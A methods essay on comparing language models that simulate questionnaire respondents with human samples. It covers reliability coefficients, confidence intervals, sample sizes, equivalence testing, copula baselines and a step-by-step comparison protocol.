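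| Workplace sample | 263 employees in *Plausible but Not Valid* | Simulating similar employees | People in general |
| Acquaintances | 63 people in *PICon* | Checking that people can do the task | Any named population |
| Copied coefficient | The ICC of 0.78 in *Plausible but Not Valid* | A rough idea of plausible values | A pass mark for models |

No single sample suits every test, so Chidichimo and colleagues use twenty human sources. Where the data allow, they compare a model with the same respondents on the same questionnaire. With this approach, a model's results on two tests may differ because the human samples differ.

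### Copying a coefficient from another study

A coefficient from a test manual or an earlier paper is the cheapest baseline and the easiest to misuse. Because reliability depends on how much the respondents differ, it changes from one population to the next. If the error variance is the same in both groups, then

$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{old}}^2}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{new}}^2}\,(1 - r_{\text{old}})$$

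where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores in each group.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 23 of 31 models reached the human reliability of 0.78. Suppose the models' answers stayed the same, but the Lithuanian employees' scores had a standard deviation 20% smaller than in the group that produced that figure. The employees' reliability would be 1 − 0.22 / 0.64, or 0.66, and 28 of the 31 models would pass. If the standard deviation were 20% larger, their reliability would be 1 − 0.22 / 1.44, or 0.85. Since the median model scored 0.87, at least 16 models would still pass, but possibly not all 23.

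A researcher who knows the spread in both groups can also use the formula in reverse, to adjust a published coefficient before making a comparison. This is better than using the published number unchanged, but it still assumes that the new group answers as carefully as the old one.

### Which people should a model resemble?

When a model is meant to simulate a particular population, such as Lithuanian employees, that population is the comparison group. The choice is harder for a researcher describing the model's own character, because a model has no nationality, age or occupation that would place it in a particular norm group.

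Comparing models with everybody doesn't solve this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers the whole world population as an ideal reference for measuring abilities, but notes that behaviour in large countries such as India and China would dominate it. A sample of all ages and states of health would also include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so "human-level" would be easier to reach than with a sample of healthy, educated adults. For questionnaires, the practical solution is to name the group in the claim, for example by saying that a model scored as more agreeable than American adults on an online panel, instead of "more agreeable than people".

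Models also resemble some groups more than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans, and another study in which models' answers to international surveys leaned towards Western, English-speaking and urban populations. Online panels can lean the same way. Park and colleagues' participants were more educated and more Democratic than the quotas specified, so a model with that lean would seem more humanlike when compared with them than with a sample that met the quotas. The effect may be small for newer models with personas, since Park and colleagues' simulations had almost no political lean.

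The language in which the comparison group answers also matters. When *Plausible but Not Valid* switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, the average answer to an item moved by 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini but by 0.80 for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The employees answered only in Lithuanian, so we don't know how far a bilingual person's answers would have moved. Comparing Grok's English answers with the employees' Lithuanian ones would mix the effect of language with any other differences between the model and the employees.

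Self-selection can affect reliability as well as averages. People who volunteer to answer 300 questions about their personality are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may understand themselves better. A retest adds another round of selection because it measures only the people who return. They are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, and if so, the retest figure is higher than it would be for everyone who started. Both effects would raise the human standard, so a model that falls slightly short of it might still be as consistent as an ordinary person.

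### Careless answers

Some people click through a questionnaire without reading it. If a share *p* of the sample answers at random on both occasions, and these answers have the same average and spread as everybody else's, the retest correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-p)\,r_{\text{careful}}$$

With 10% careless respondents, a correlation of 0.88 falls to 0.79.

Careless people don't always answer at random, though. Somebody who ticks 4 for every item on both occasions has perfect exact agreement. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, a few such people also raise alpha if some tick all 4s and others all 2s. Removing careless respondents can therefore raise or lower a human baseline.

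Researchers differ in how strictly they screen respondents. Jung and colleagues included two items that told people which option to choose, such as "slightly disagree", and dropped anyone who answered either one incorrectly. Meyer and colleagues excluded nobody from their human samples, although Johnson may have screened the archive data before publishing it. They also kept every model, including five that gave the same number throughout, and then repeated the central analysis without those five.

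Models often get help that people don't. When a model in *Plausible but Not Valid* returned an incomplete or out-of-range set of answers, the software showed it the faulty response with a stricter reminder and asked again. Retrying is reasonable if the aim is usable data, but employees who skipped a question did not get a second chance.

Researchers who want to know whether a model answers as coherently as an attentive person should remove careless respondents from the human sample. But a simulation of the data a survey company would receive should include them, because they will be in the real data.

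### When people answered, and how long they waited

The Lithuanian employees answered in March and April 2020, during the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. Alpha was 0.92 for their attitudes towards change, near the top of the published range. *Plausible but Not Valid* suggests that the lockdown had made these attitudes unusually prominent and coherent. The lockdown may also have made people differ more, which would raise alpha even if the items measured the attitude no better. The work-performance questionnaire had less to do with the crisis, and its total score had an alpha of only 0.72.

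The models in that study date from late 2024 to mid-2026, so they could only know about the circumstances of 2020 from their training data and the personas. In one condition, the researchers added a sentence describing the changes at each person's organisation. Similarity to the human data fell by an average of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing the circumstances may be a weak substitute for having lived through them, or the lockdown may have mattered less than the researchers suppose. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

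Old data may still be useful, and average opinions may change quite slowly. Park and colleagues predicted their participants' 2024 answers to 132 General Social Survey questions from the most common answers in the public 2022 survey, and were right 56.3% of the time. The most common answers in their own sample were right 59.3% of the time, but that figure covers 150 questions, so the change of year and sample can explain only part of the difference.

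For a retest, the time between the two surveys matters more than the year they took place. On most of the questions that allow a comparison, consistency was higher among Park and colleagues' participants after two weeks than in earlier estimates from panels re-interviewed every two years. A longer gap leaves more time for real change, but the panels also included different people, so the gap may not be the only reason.

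With three rounds of answers, a researcher can separate unreliable measurement from real change. Suppose that the reliability ρ is the same each time, that errors are unrelated between rounds, and that true scores in rounds 1 and 3 are related only through round 2. Then

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where r₁₂ is the correlation between rounds 1 and 2, and so on. If neighbouring rounds correlate 0.72 and the first and last correlate 0.65, the reliability is 0.72² / 0.65, or about 0.80. The remaining loss comes from people who really changed.

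This is a fairer comparison for a model's rerun than a raw retest correlation over a long interval, because people can change during that interval, while the model stays the same between runs. People's passing moods still count as error, however.

Two rounds can't provide this estimate, and in Park and colleagues' study, people answered the first round of surveys after a two-hour interview about their lives but the second without one. The interview may have changed how some of them described themselves, so part of the apparent inconsistency may come from the study's design.

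### Giving people and models the same test

People usually fill in a questionnaire one page at a time. They remember roughly what they answered earlier but can't look ahead. A model that gets each item in a new conversation can't remember its earlier answers, and one that gets the whole form in a single prompt can take the last item into account before answering the first.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compared putting all 68 items in one prompt with splitting them across three prompts, or across twelve prompts of one subscale each. Using three prompts shifted the scores of five models by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations of the individual shifts. Two identical runs would differ by about 0.09 with 100 personas and about 0.16 with the 30 used here, so the change is real but modest. With twelve prompts, the shift reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper describes the twelve-prompt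 version as the closest to how people experience short pages, but people remember earlier pages and the models did not remember earlier prompts.

A continuing conversation with one item at a time comes closer to the human context. Meyer and colleagues tried this with their open-weight models. They also used the recorded answers of 1,507 people who had completed the risk-taking tests in a laboratory. Before each question, they gave the model one person's answers so far and recorded its probabilities for the next answer. This matches the human context exactly, but it changes what the test measures. The model is continuing somebody else's answers, so the results depend little on its own consistency.

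Instructions and question presentation can also differ between models and people. *Plausible but Not Valid* asked its personas to use the full scale and not to adjust answers to look good. The researchers wrote this request for the models, not for the 2020 survey. Jung and colleagues added stricter answering instructions to stop models from refusing sensitive items. In Park and colleagues' study, people answered the BFI-44 as a whole in random order, while Claude received at most four questions per prompt.

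Option order can matter most, as one of the risk tests in the 56-model study shows. Respondents choose between a riskier and a safer lottery. The laboratory had shuffled the two options for every person and every problem, but the models saw them in a fixed order.

A respondent who always picks option B appears to love risk if B is the riskier lottery in eight problems out of ten, because they choose the riskier lottery 80% of the time. If the order of the options is shuffled, the same habit leads to the riskier choice about half the time.

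Shuffling also changes the apparent reliability. In Meyer and colleagues' model, θ is the trait, *b* the response bias and *k* the keying, here +1 if B is the riskier option and −1 if A is. After scoring every choice so that a higher number means more risk, the covariance between problems *i* and *j* across respondents is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{fixed}} = \sigma_\theta^2 + k_i k_j\,\sigma_b^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shuffled}} = \sigma_\theta^2$$

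With a fixed order, position bias increases the covariance between two problems when the riskier option is in the same position in both, and reduces it otherwise. With shuffled options, the two cases are equally common across people, so their effects on the covariance cancel out and the bias behaves like noise. A group of people and a group of models with identical traits and biases would therefore get different reliabilities on this test.

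This affects only one of the 29 measures, so it can't explain the study's main pattern. But anyone comparing people and models on the lotteries alone would have to shuffle the options for both.

### The average person and the typical person

Meyer and colleagues found that the median proprietary model was about as biased as the median person on two of the five traits. However, proprietary models were consistently more biased than the "average person", whose answers are the mean of everyone's answers.

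They prefer the second comparison because averaging removes noise, and one person's noise is indeed considerable. The bias estimate for neuroticism rests on 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, and if each answer contains random error with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{33}+\frac{1}{27}}$$

For σ = 1, this is 0.13 points, so someone with no bias would on average show an apparent bias of about 0.10 points in one direction or the other.

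Averaging across people, however, removes real differences between them as well as noise. Suppose that people's true biases follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The typical person's true bias is then 0.16 points, ignoring the sign, but noise makes it look like 0.19. The average bias across people is zero because opposite leanings cancel out. Noise accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.19 difference, and the rest is real variation between people. A model with a bias of 0.16 would therefore look badly biased next to the average, even though its bias is typical of an individual person.

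A better way to remove the noise is to subtract its estimated variance from the variance of the individual bias estimates, which leaves the variance of people's true biases. The researcher can then see how many people are more biased than a given model. The average person is the right comparison for other questions, such as whether people as a group lean towards agreement.

Averaging models has the same effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* averaged the answers that its 37 models gave for each persona. The averaged answers scored 0.56 on the study's 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the human data, lower than any single model. The models' errors were too similar to cancel out, and averaging removed much of the variation between personas.

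### Applying published guidance

Guidance on human baselines comes mostly from tests of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It then compares the system with the distribution of individual scores, rather than a single average, and reports the percentage of people the system outperforms.

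*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Reports should also describe the conditions of the human test and any differences from the AI version. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting AI evaluations, has researchers pilot the test and calibrate its baselines before the main run.

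Jung and colleagues' rewording experiment mostly meets these standards. The paper reports the sample size, recruitment method, payment, quotas and exclusions, and compares each model with the distribution of individuals. But the procedures for people and models differed in ways that Burnell and colleagues would want to avoid. People answered each test as a whole in random order, with the original instructions, while the models got single items with extra instructions.

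The choice of population is less clear-cut. Jung and colleagues set their education quotas to match the census, whereas Burnell and colleagues would leave out adults without an upper secondary education. If those adults changed their answers more often than other participants, excluding them would raise the lower boundary of the human range, and some models that passed might then fail.

For reversed answer options, Jung and colleagues relied on earlier research instead of testing people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would allow such a reference point, as long as the report describes how the researchers arrived at it and why a human comparison was not feasible.

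Part of Burnell and colleagues' advice needs changing for personality questionnaires, because a simulated respondent that is more consistent than 99% of people imitates people poorly, even though outperforming 99% of people on a reasoning test is a good result.

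## How many people are needed and how to test for a match

Even a well-chosen group of people gives only an estimate of how consistent its population is. Another 30 people recruited in the same way would have a different retest correlation, so a model might seem too consistent compared with the first group but not the second.

### The uncertainty in a human baseline

A correlation can't exceed 1, so a high one has more room to err downwards than upwards. Fisher's transformation removes most of this lopsidedness:

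$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\text{with standard error}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a retest correlation of 0.78, z is 1.045. With 30 people, the standard error of z is 1/√27, or 0.192, so the 95% interval for z is 1.045 ± 0.377. This converts back to a correlation between 0.58 and 0.89. With 263 people, the interval is 0.73 to 0.82.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compares its models with a human reliability of 0.78 but doesn't say how many people that figure came from. With 30 people, only about nine models would lie clearly above the human interval, compared with 18 if there were 263 people.

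For Cronbach's alpha, the psychometrician Leonard Feldt derived an interval in the 1960s. Luh (2024), in *A General Framework for Planning the Number of Items/Subjects*, uses it to plan studies. If α is the true value, α̂ the value in the sample, *k* the number of items and *n* the number of people, then

$$\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha} \sim F_{(n-1)(k-1),\; n-1}$$

where F is a standard distribution that statistical software can look up. Douglas Bonett's approximation needs only a calculator:

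$$1-(1-\hat\alpha)\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2k}{(k-1)(n-2)}}\right)$$

The table applies Fisher's method to a retest correlation of 0.78 and Bonett's to an alpha of 0.80 on a ten-item scale.

| People | 95% interval, retest 0.78 | 95% interval, alpha 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.58 to 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 150 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 263 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
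| 1,052 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Feldt's method gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.89 for 30 people, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of people. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval.

Alpha also tends to come out slightly too low in small samples, as Maydeu-Olivares, Coffman and Hartmann point out in *Asymptotically Distribution-Free (ADF) Interval Estimation of Coefficient Alpha*. This makes a model look slightly more coherent relative to people, but the bias is tiny compared with the random error. With 30 people, a common correction raises an alpha of 0.80 to only about 0.81.

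Researchers often leave out the confidence interval. According to Oosterwijk et al., even agencies that assess psychological tests tend to call a reliability good when the sample value exceeds a cutoff, without checking whether the true value might be below it. Counting how many models reach 0.78 has the same weakness.

### Sample sizes for alpha, retests and factor analysis

The number of people a study needs depends on what it is meant to show. The table lists sample sizes that give a study an 80% chance of showing it. Most come from *A Review on Sample Size Determination for Cronbach's Alpha Test* (Bujang, Omar and Baharum, 2018). The figure of 123 comes from Luh, and the 409 follows from the formula Bujang and colleagues use.

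| Aim | People |
|---|---|
| Show that an alpha of 0.70 is above zero, 15 items | 14 |
| Show that an alpha of 0.70 is above 0.50, 15 items | 67 |
| Estimate an alpha of 0.70 with an interval at most 0.20 wide, 4 items | 123 |
| Distinguish alphas of 0.70 and 0.80 in two groups, 15 items | 207 per group |
| Distinguish alphas of 0.80 and 0.85 in two groups, 15 items | 409 per group |

Fourteen people are enough to show that an established questionnaire isn't pure noise, which hardly anybody doubts. Comparing two groups takes far more.

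The figure of 123 people includes a safety margin because the width of an interval varies by chance. Bonett's simpler formula leaves out this margin and gives 99 people for the same aim. In Luh's simulation, samples of 99 people produced a narrow enough interval only 54% of the time.

Bujang and colleagues also cite a rule by Halil Yurdugül based on the first eigenvalue, which is the variance captured by the strongest single dimension, in units of one item's variance. Under this rule, 30 people are enough if the first eigenvalue exceeds 6, and 100 are enough if it is between 3 and 6. The rule is for estimating one alpha, so it doesn't justify using only 30 people for a comparison with a model.

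*Plausible but Not Valid* found that the models' alphas exceeded the human ones by a median of 0.05. By the figures above, its samples of 263 people and at most 100 simulated respondents per model were too small to establish a gap of that size for one model on one scale. The models' alphas were higher in 79% of model-subscale combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all 37 models are compared with the same human alphas. If one of those came out 0.03 too low by chance, every model would look more coherent relative to people on that scale.

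For a retest correlation near 0.78, Fisher's method implies about 65 people for an interval 0.20 wide and about 240 for one 0.10 wide.

Factor analysis usually needs the largest sample because it uses every correlation between items. With 100 people, the correlation between two unrelated items will be above 0.20 or below -0.20 about one time in 20. A 60-item questionnaire has 1,770 pairs of items, so nearly 90 such correlations could arise by chance. Common rules of thumb are five to ten people per item, or at least 200 or 300 in total. Fewer can be enough when each factor has many items with strong loadings. Chidichimo and colleagues require at least 30 people for most of their estimates and 100 for comparisons of factor structure, but present these as minimums for reporting a result, not as a guarantee that it is valid.

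### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Suppose 30 people have a retest correlation of 0.78 and 30 simulated people have one of 0.60. The difference in Fisher's z is 0.35, with a standard error of √(2/27), or 0.27. The p-value is about 0.20, so a researcher could report "no significant difference between the model and people".

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a large one. With 263 in each group, the same two correlations would differ significantly (p < 0.001).

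In a test for a difference, the researcher assumes that the groups are equal and rejects that assumption only when the evidence is strong. If the researcher treats a non-significant result as a match, recruiting very few people makes a match easier to find, because a small sample is less likely to provide strong evidence of a difference.

Jung and colleagues also pass models by default, rejecting a model's consistency under rewording only if it is an outlier among their human participants. They acknowledge that the human sample is relatively small. If the human scores follow a bell curve, sampling error alone gives the lower boundary for outliers a 95% interval of about half a standard deviation in either direction. Another sample of the same size could therefore change the verdicts on models near that boundary.

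### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model and people differ by at least some margin Δ. Researchers then need evidence that the difference is smaller. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference of −Δ or lower and the other to rule out a difference of +Δ or higher. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

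The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model matches people if the margin is wide enough. Chidichimo and colleagues require tolerances that suit the planned use and are fixed in advance. For alpha, the margin can be based on how reliability affects other results. Raising a scale's reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 multiplies its correlations with other variables by √(0.90/0.80), an increase of about 6%. A researcher who can accept an error of that size could choose Δ = 0.10.

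Suppose people have an alpha of 0.80 on a ten-item scale and simulated people have 0.84. Padilla (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the coefficient alpha difference from two independent samples (groups)*, describes how to combine the two separate intervals, L₁ to U₁ for the model and L₂ to U₂ for people, into one for the difference:

$$\text{lower} = (\hat\alpha_1-\hat\alpha_2)-\sqrt{(\hat\alpha_1-L_1)^2+(U_2-\hat\alpha_2)^2}$$

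$$\text{upper} = (\hat\alpha_1-\hat\alpha_2)+\sqrt{(U_1-\hat\alpha_1)^2+(\hat\alpha_2-L_2)^2}$$

With 150 in each group, Bonett's formula, using 1.645 instead of 1.96, gives a 90% interval for reliability of 0.804 to 0.869 for the model and 0.755 to 0.837 for people. The difference in reliability is 0.04. Its lower limit is 0.04 − √(0.036² + 0.037²), or −0.01, and its upper limit is 0.04 + √(0.029² + 0.045²), or 0.09. This interval fits inside ±0.10, so the result counts as a match.

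| In each group | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Match within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.08 to 0.17 | No | Not shown |
| 150 | −0.01 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 in each group, the model is both significantly different from people and equivalent to them, because the difference is real but smaller than the researcher cares about. With 30 in each group, the interval is about 0.25 wide and the allowed range is only 0.20 wide, so even a perfect model would almost never pass the test for a match.

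A margin should normally apply in both directions. Bang and colleagues call a simulation's retest reliability "human-level" if it is at least 0.9 times the human value. Personas that never change their answers would also meet this threshold. But Bang and colleagues penalised deviations in both directions when choosing settings.

### What to resample

Formulas like Bonett's exist for only some statistics. For the rest, researchers can use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the statistic each time. The spread of these values estimates the sampling error, but deciding which units to draw is difficult.

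To generalise to other people, a study has to resample people and keep each person's answers together. If 150 people answer 60 items, resampling the 9,000 answers one by one would treat them as independent and destroy the correlations that alpha depends on. Chidichimo and colleagues resample whole people 500 times. If each persona imitates a particular person, the two should also be resampled as a pair.

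Resampling people doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of items. Chidichimo and colleagues' test of duplicate items has only three pairs. Suppose 500 people repeated 65%, 73% and 81% of their answers to three such pairs (invented figures). The average for those three pairs is 73%, with an interval of only about ±2 points. As an estimate for duplicate personality items in general, the same average has an interval of about ±20 points, which only more items can narrow.

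A claim about language models in general requires resampling models, preferably whole families, because versions of one model are not independent. Repeated runs are enough if the claim is only about a single model with a fixed prompt.

More runs can't compensate for a small human sample, because the squared standard error of a difference between people and a model is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{n_{\text{people}}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{n_{\text{model}}}$$

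and additional simulated answers shrink only the second term. In the example with 30 in each group, unlimited simulated respondents would narrow the interval from −0.08 to 0.17 to only −0.03 to 0.16. It still wouldn't fit inside the margin.

Repeating the same personas helps even less. For a single scale with an ICC of 0.87 from 30 personas, running each persona twice gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.94. Twenty runs each narrow it to 0.81 to 0.92, and even infinitely many would barely narrow it further, because the study would still contain only 30 personas. Model fees for all the experiments in *Plausible but Not Valid*, which used 37 models, were only about $390, so in most studies any spare money should go to recruiting people.

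The usual bootstrap interval is taken directly from the percentiles of the recalculated values. In Padilla's simulations of differences in alpha, this interval was too wide with 150 or fewer people per group and accurate with 200 or more. Bonett and Wright's formula did reasonably well in smaller groups, except with yes/no items. The simple formulas don't apply if a survey company has weighted its respondents or recruited them in clusters. *Suggestion of confidence interval methods for the Cronbach alpha* proposes alternatives for these cases.

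### How well would real people score?

Some comparisons with people use a score that has no natural pass mark. Researchers can provide one by scoring real answers as if a model had produced them, which gives the human ceiling. *Plausible but Not Valid* does this for its similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.25\,D + 0.25\,C + 0.20\,R + 0.20\,M + 0.10\,G$$

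- *D* (distribution) measures how similar the answer frequencies are, averaged over the 68 items.
- *C* (correlation) is the correlation between the 2,278 inter-item correlations in the simulated data and the same ones in people.
- *R* (reliability) is 1 minus the difference in alpha on the scale of attitudes towards change.
- *M* (mediation) concerns the indirect effect of attitudes on work performance through engagement. This effect is 0.16 in people, and *M* is 1 minus twice the model's error, but never below 0.
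- *G* (group differences) covers 96 comparisons, such as managers against other staff on one scale. It combines how often the simulated difference has the right direction with whether the differences have the right size on average.

The study also tests factor structure, including Tucker's phi against its chance level, but keeps this out of the score.

Besides language models, the researchers scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that does not use the items' meaning. It draws a set of correlated random numbers for each simulated person and converts each number to a percentile. It then picks the answer at that percentile of the human distribution for the item. If 30% of people answered 1 or 2 and another 40% answered 3, the 55th percentile gives a 3. The simulated data have approximately the same answer frequencies and correlations as the human data.

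| | Score | *D* | *C* | *R* | *M* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the 100 simulated people | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Real answers of 53 held-out people | 0.825 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best model, MiniMax M3 | 0.814 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Every item drawn independently | 0.444 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

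For MiniMax M3, 0.886 is a better comparison than 0.825, because a ceiling is only fair at the same sample size. The score of 0.825 makes the model look almost as good as real people, but the human sample had only 53 people, and its correlations were noisier than those from the model's 100 simulated people. About two thirds of the gap between the two scores comes from *C*.

Even 0.886 is somewhat too high, because the 100 people were among the 263 in the human reference. Their average is therefore closer to the reference average than the average of 100 new people would be, with less than half the error variance (1/100 − 1/263 = 0.0062, compared with 1/100 + 1/263 = 0.0138). Bang and colleagues avoid this overlap by comparing two separate human samples of equal size and repeating the comparison for 200 random half-samples.

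The mediation part can hardly distinguish real people from noise. The real answers of the 100 people score only 0.71, because their indirect effect differs from the full sample's by about 0.15. The generator that draws every item independently, and so has practically no indirect effect, scores 0.67.

MiniMax M3's main advantage over the copula is its near-perfect 1.00. If that value were 0.71, as it was for the real people, its total would be about 0.76. The 37 models' indirect effects ranged from below zero to 1.19, so one of them could easily have been almost exactly 0.16 by chance.

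The total is also noisy in small samples. When the researchers scored Claude Opus 4.7 six times with 30 simulated people and the same settings, the scores spanned a range of 0.12, more than the gap between the best model and the real answers. The published intervals are narrower, about 0.04 wide on average, but they are calculated assuming 100 respondents and exclude the uncertainty in *M* and *G*.

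### Objections to the score and the copula

The weights of 0.25 for correlations and 0.10 for group differences have no basis in psychometrics, but the researchers fixed them before querying any model, so they couldn't have chosen them to get a preferred result. They then tried three alternative sets of weights. The table adds the human scores under equal weights and for correlation and reliability only, calculated from the component scores.

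| Weights | Best model | Copula fitted to others | Same 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Equal | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Correlation and reliability only | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| More on mediation and group differences | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Because of this objection, we can't rank the best model and the copula against each other. Real answers score better than the best model in every row, but the difference in the last row is too small to be conclusive.

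The weights also don't show how much each part affects the ranking. Reliability has a weight of 0.20 but hardly affects the ranking, because every model scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on it. Mediation has the same weight, but models scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last with a total of 0.586, largely because it scored 0 on mediation for exaggerating the indirect effect. If it had scored 0.71 on mediation, as the real people did, its total would have been about 0.73, above the median model. Chidichimo and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each test separately, without a total or a universal pass mark.

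The copula learned from human answers to the same questionnaire, while the models received only eleven background details per person. *Plausible but Not Valid* tries to make the comparison fairer by fitting the copula to the 163 people outside the simulated sample. But the score uses all 263 people as the reference group, so the copula had still learned from 62% of them. A cleaner test would fit the copula to the 163 people and score both it and the models against the other 100.

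The researchers also gave a copula the same eleven background details the models received. When tested on people whose data had not been used to fit it, this copula did better on group differences than an ordinary copula fitted to everyone, but its total of 0.93 was no higher. The details therefore added little by this measure, which weakens the argument that the models' personas gave them valuable information the copula lacked.

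A researcher who already has 163 completed questionnaires and wants more data of the same kind can use a copula, which is practically free and did about as well as the best of 37 models. But a copula can't be fitted to a new questionnaire that nobody has answered. The study doesn't test how well models do in that case, because its three main scales were published years ago. Few models could recall the Lithuanian wording, but the models may have learned from the English versions.

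Simple generators are useful even when comparing them with a language model is unfair, because they show what a test can detect. On a large personality dataset, Chidichimo and colleagues found that a copula and a generator that drew each item independently both reproduced the answer frequencies closely. But the average error in the correlations between traits was 0.04 for the copula and 0.17 for the independent generator. Matching answer frequencies alone therefore doesn't show that a model does better than independent draws.

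### A protocol for comparing one model with 150 people

The example uses the BFI-2, which has 12 items per trait, half of them reverse-keyed.

1. **Write down the claim.** It should name the model version, the population, the questionnaire and the statistic, for example: "Given demographic personas of American adults, this model reproduces the alpha and two-week retest correlation of BFI-2 extraversion to within 0.10." A claim about behaviour or factor structure needs a different study.

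2. **Decide what counts as a respondent.** For this claim, each of the 150 people gets one persona, and repeated runs of a persona are retests. To describe the model's own character, treat it as a single respondent and report where it falls among the 150 people. That position is also uncertain. If 10% of the sample scores below the model, the 95% interval for the population is about 6% to 16%.

3. **Match the procedure.** Give people and the model the same items, response labels and instructions, one item at a time, and keep earlier answers in the model's conversation. Randomise the item order for both. Decide in advance how to handle careless people and invalid model answers, and record every retry.

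4. **Plan for a retest.** In Park and colleagues' study, 72% of those who finished the first round returned after two weeks. At that rate, a researcher has to start with about 209 people to end with 150. Run each persona twice with the same prompt and once with reworded instructions, and report the two comparisons separately.

5. **Check the reverse-keyed items.** Before flipping any answers, calculate the average of the forward-keyed and of the reverse-keyed items for every respondent. Report their correlation and the average response bias for people and for the model. If the bias differs clearly, a matching alpha doesn't show that the answers are coherent for the same reason.

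6. **Fix the margin and check that it is achievable.** With a true alpha of about 0.87 in both groups, a margin of 0.10 would pass almost every time, but a margin of 0.05 would pass a little less than half the time. If the claim required all five traits to match within 0.05, a perfect model would fail about 98% of the time, assuming that the traits' errors are independent. For a retest correlation of 0.80, even a margin of 0.10 gives a perfect model only about even odds, so a study mainly about retests should recruit more people.

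7. **Calculate the 90% interval and allow three verdicts.** An interval entirely inside the margin is a match, one entirely outside is a mismatch, and anything else is undecided. Suppose people's retest correlation is 0.80 and the model's is 0.98. The interval for the difference is about 0.14 to 0.23, so the model is too consistent. One hundred and fifty people are enough to show a mismatch this large, even though they may not be enough to confirm a match.

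8. **Add a human ceiling and a simple generator.** Split the people at random into two groups of 75 and score one against the other, as if a model had produced its answers. Fit a copula to the first group and score it against the second. Score 75 personas against the second group as well, using the personas of people in the first, and repeat this for many random splits.

9. **Report enough for somebody else to repeat the comparison.** This includes the model version and date, full prompts, sampling settings, failed answers, and the number of people recruited, excluded and lost before the retest. Give every estimate with its interval and the margin, state what was resampled, and publish undecided results along with the rest.
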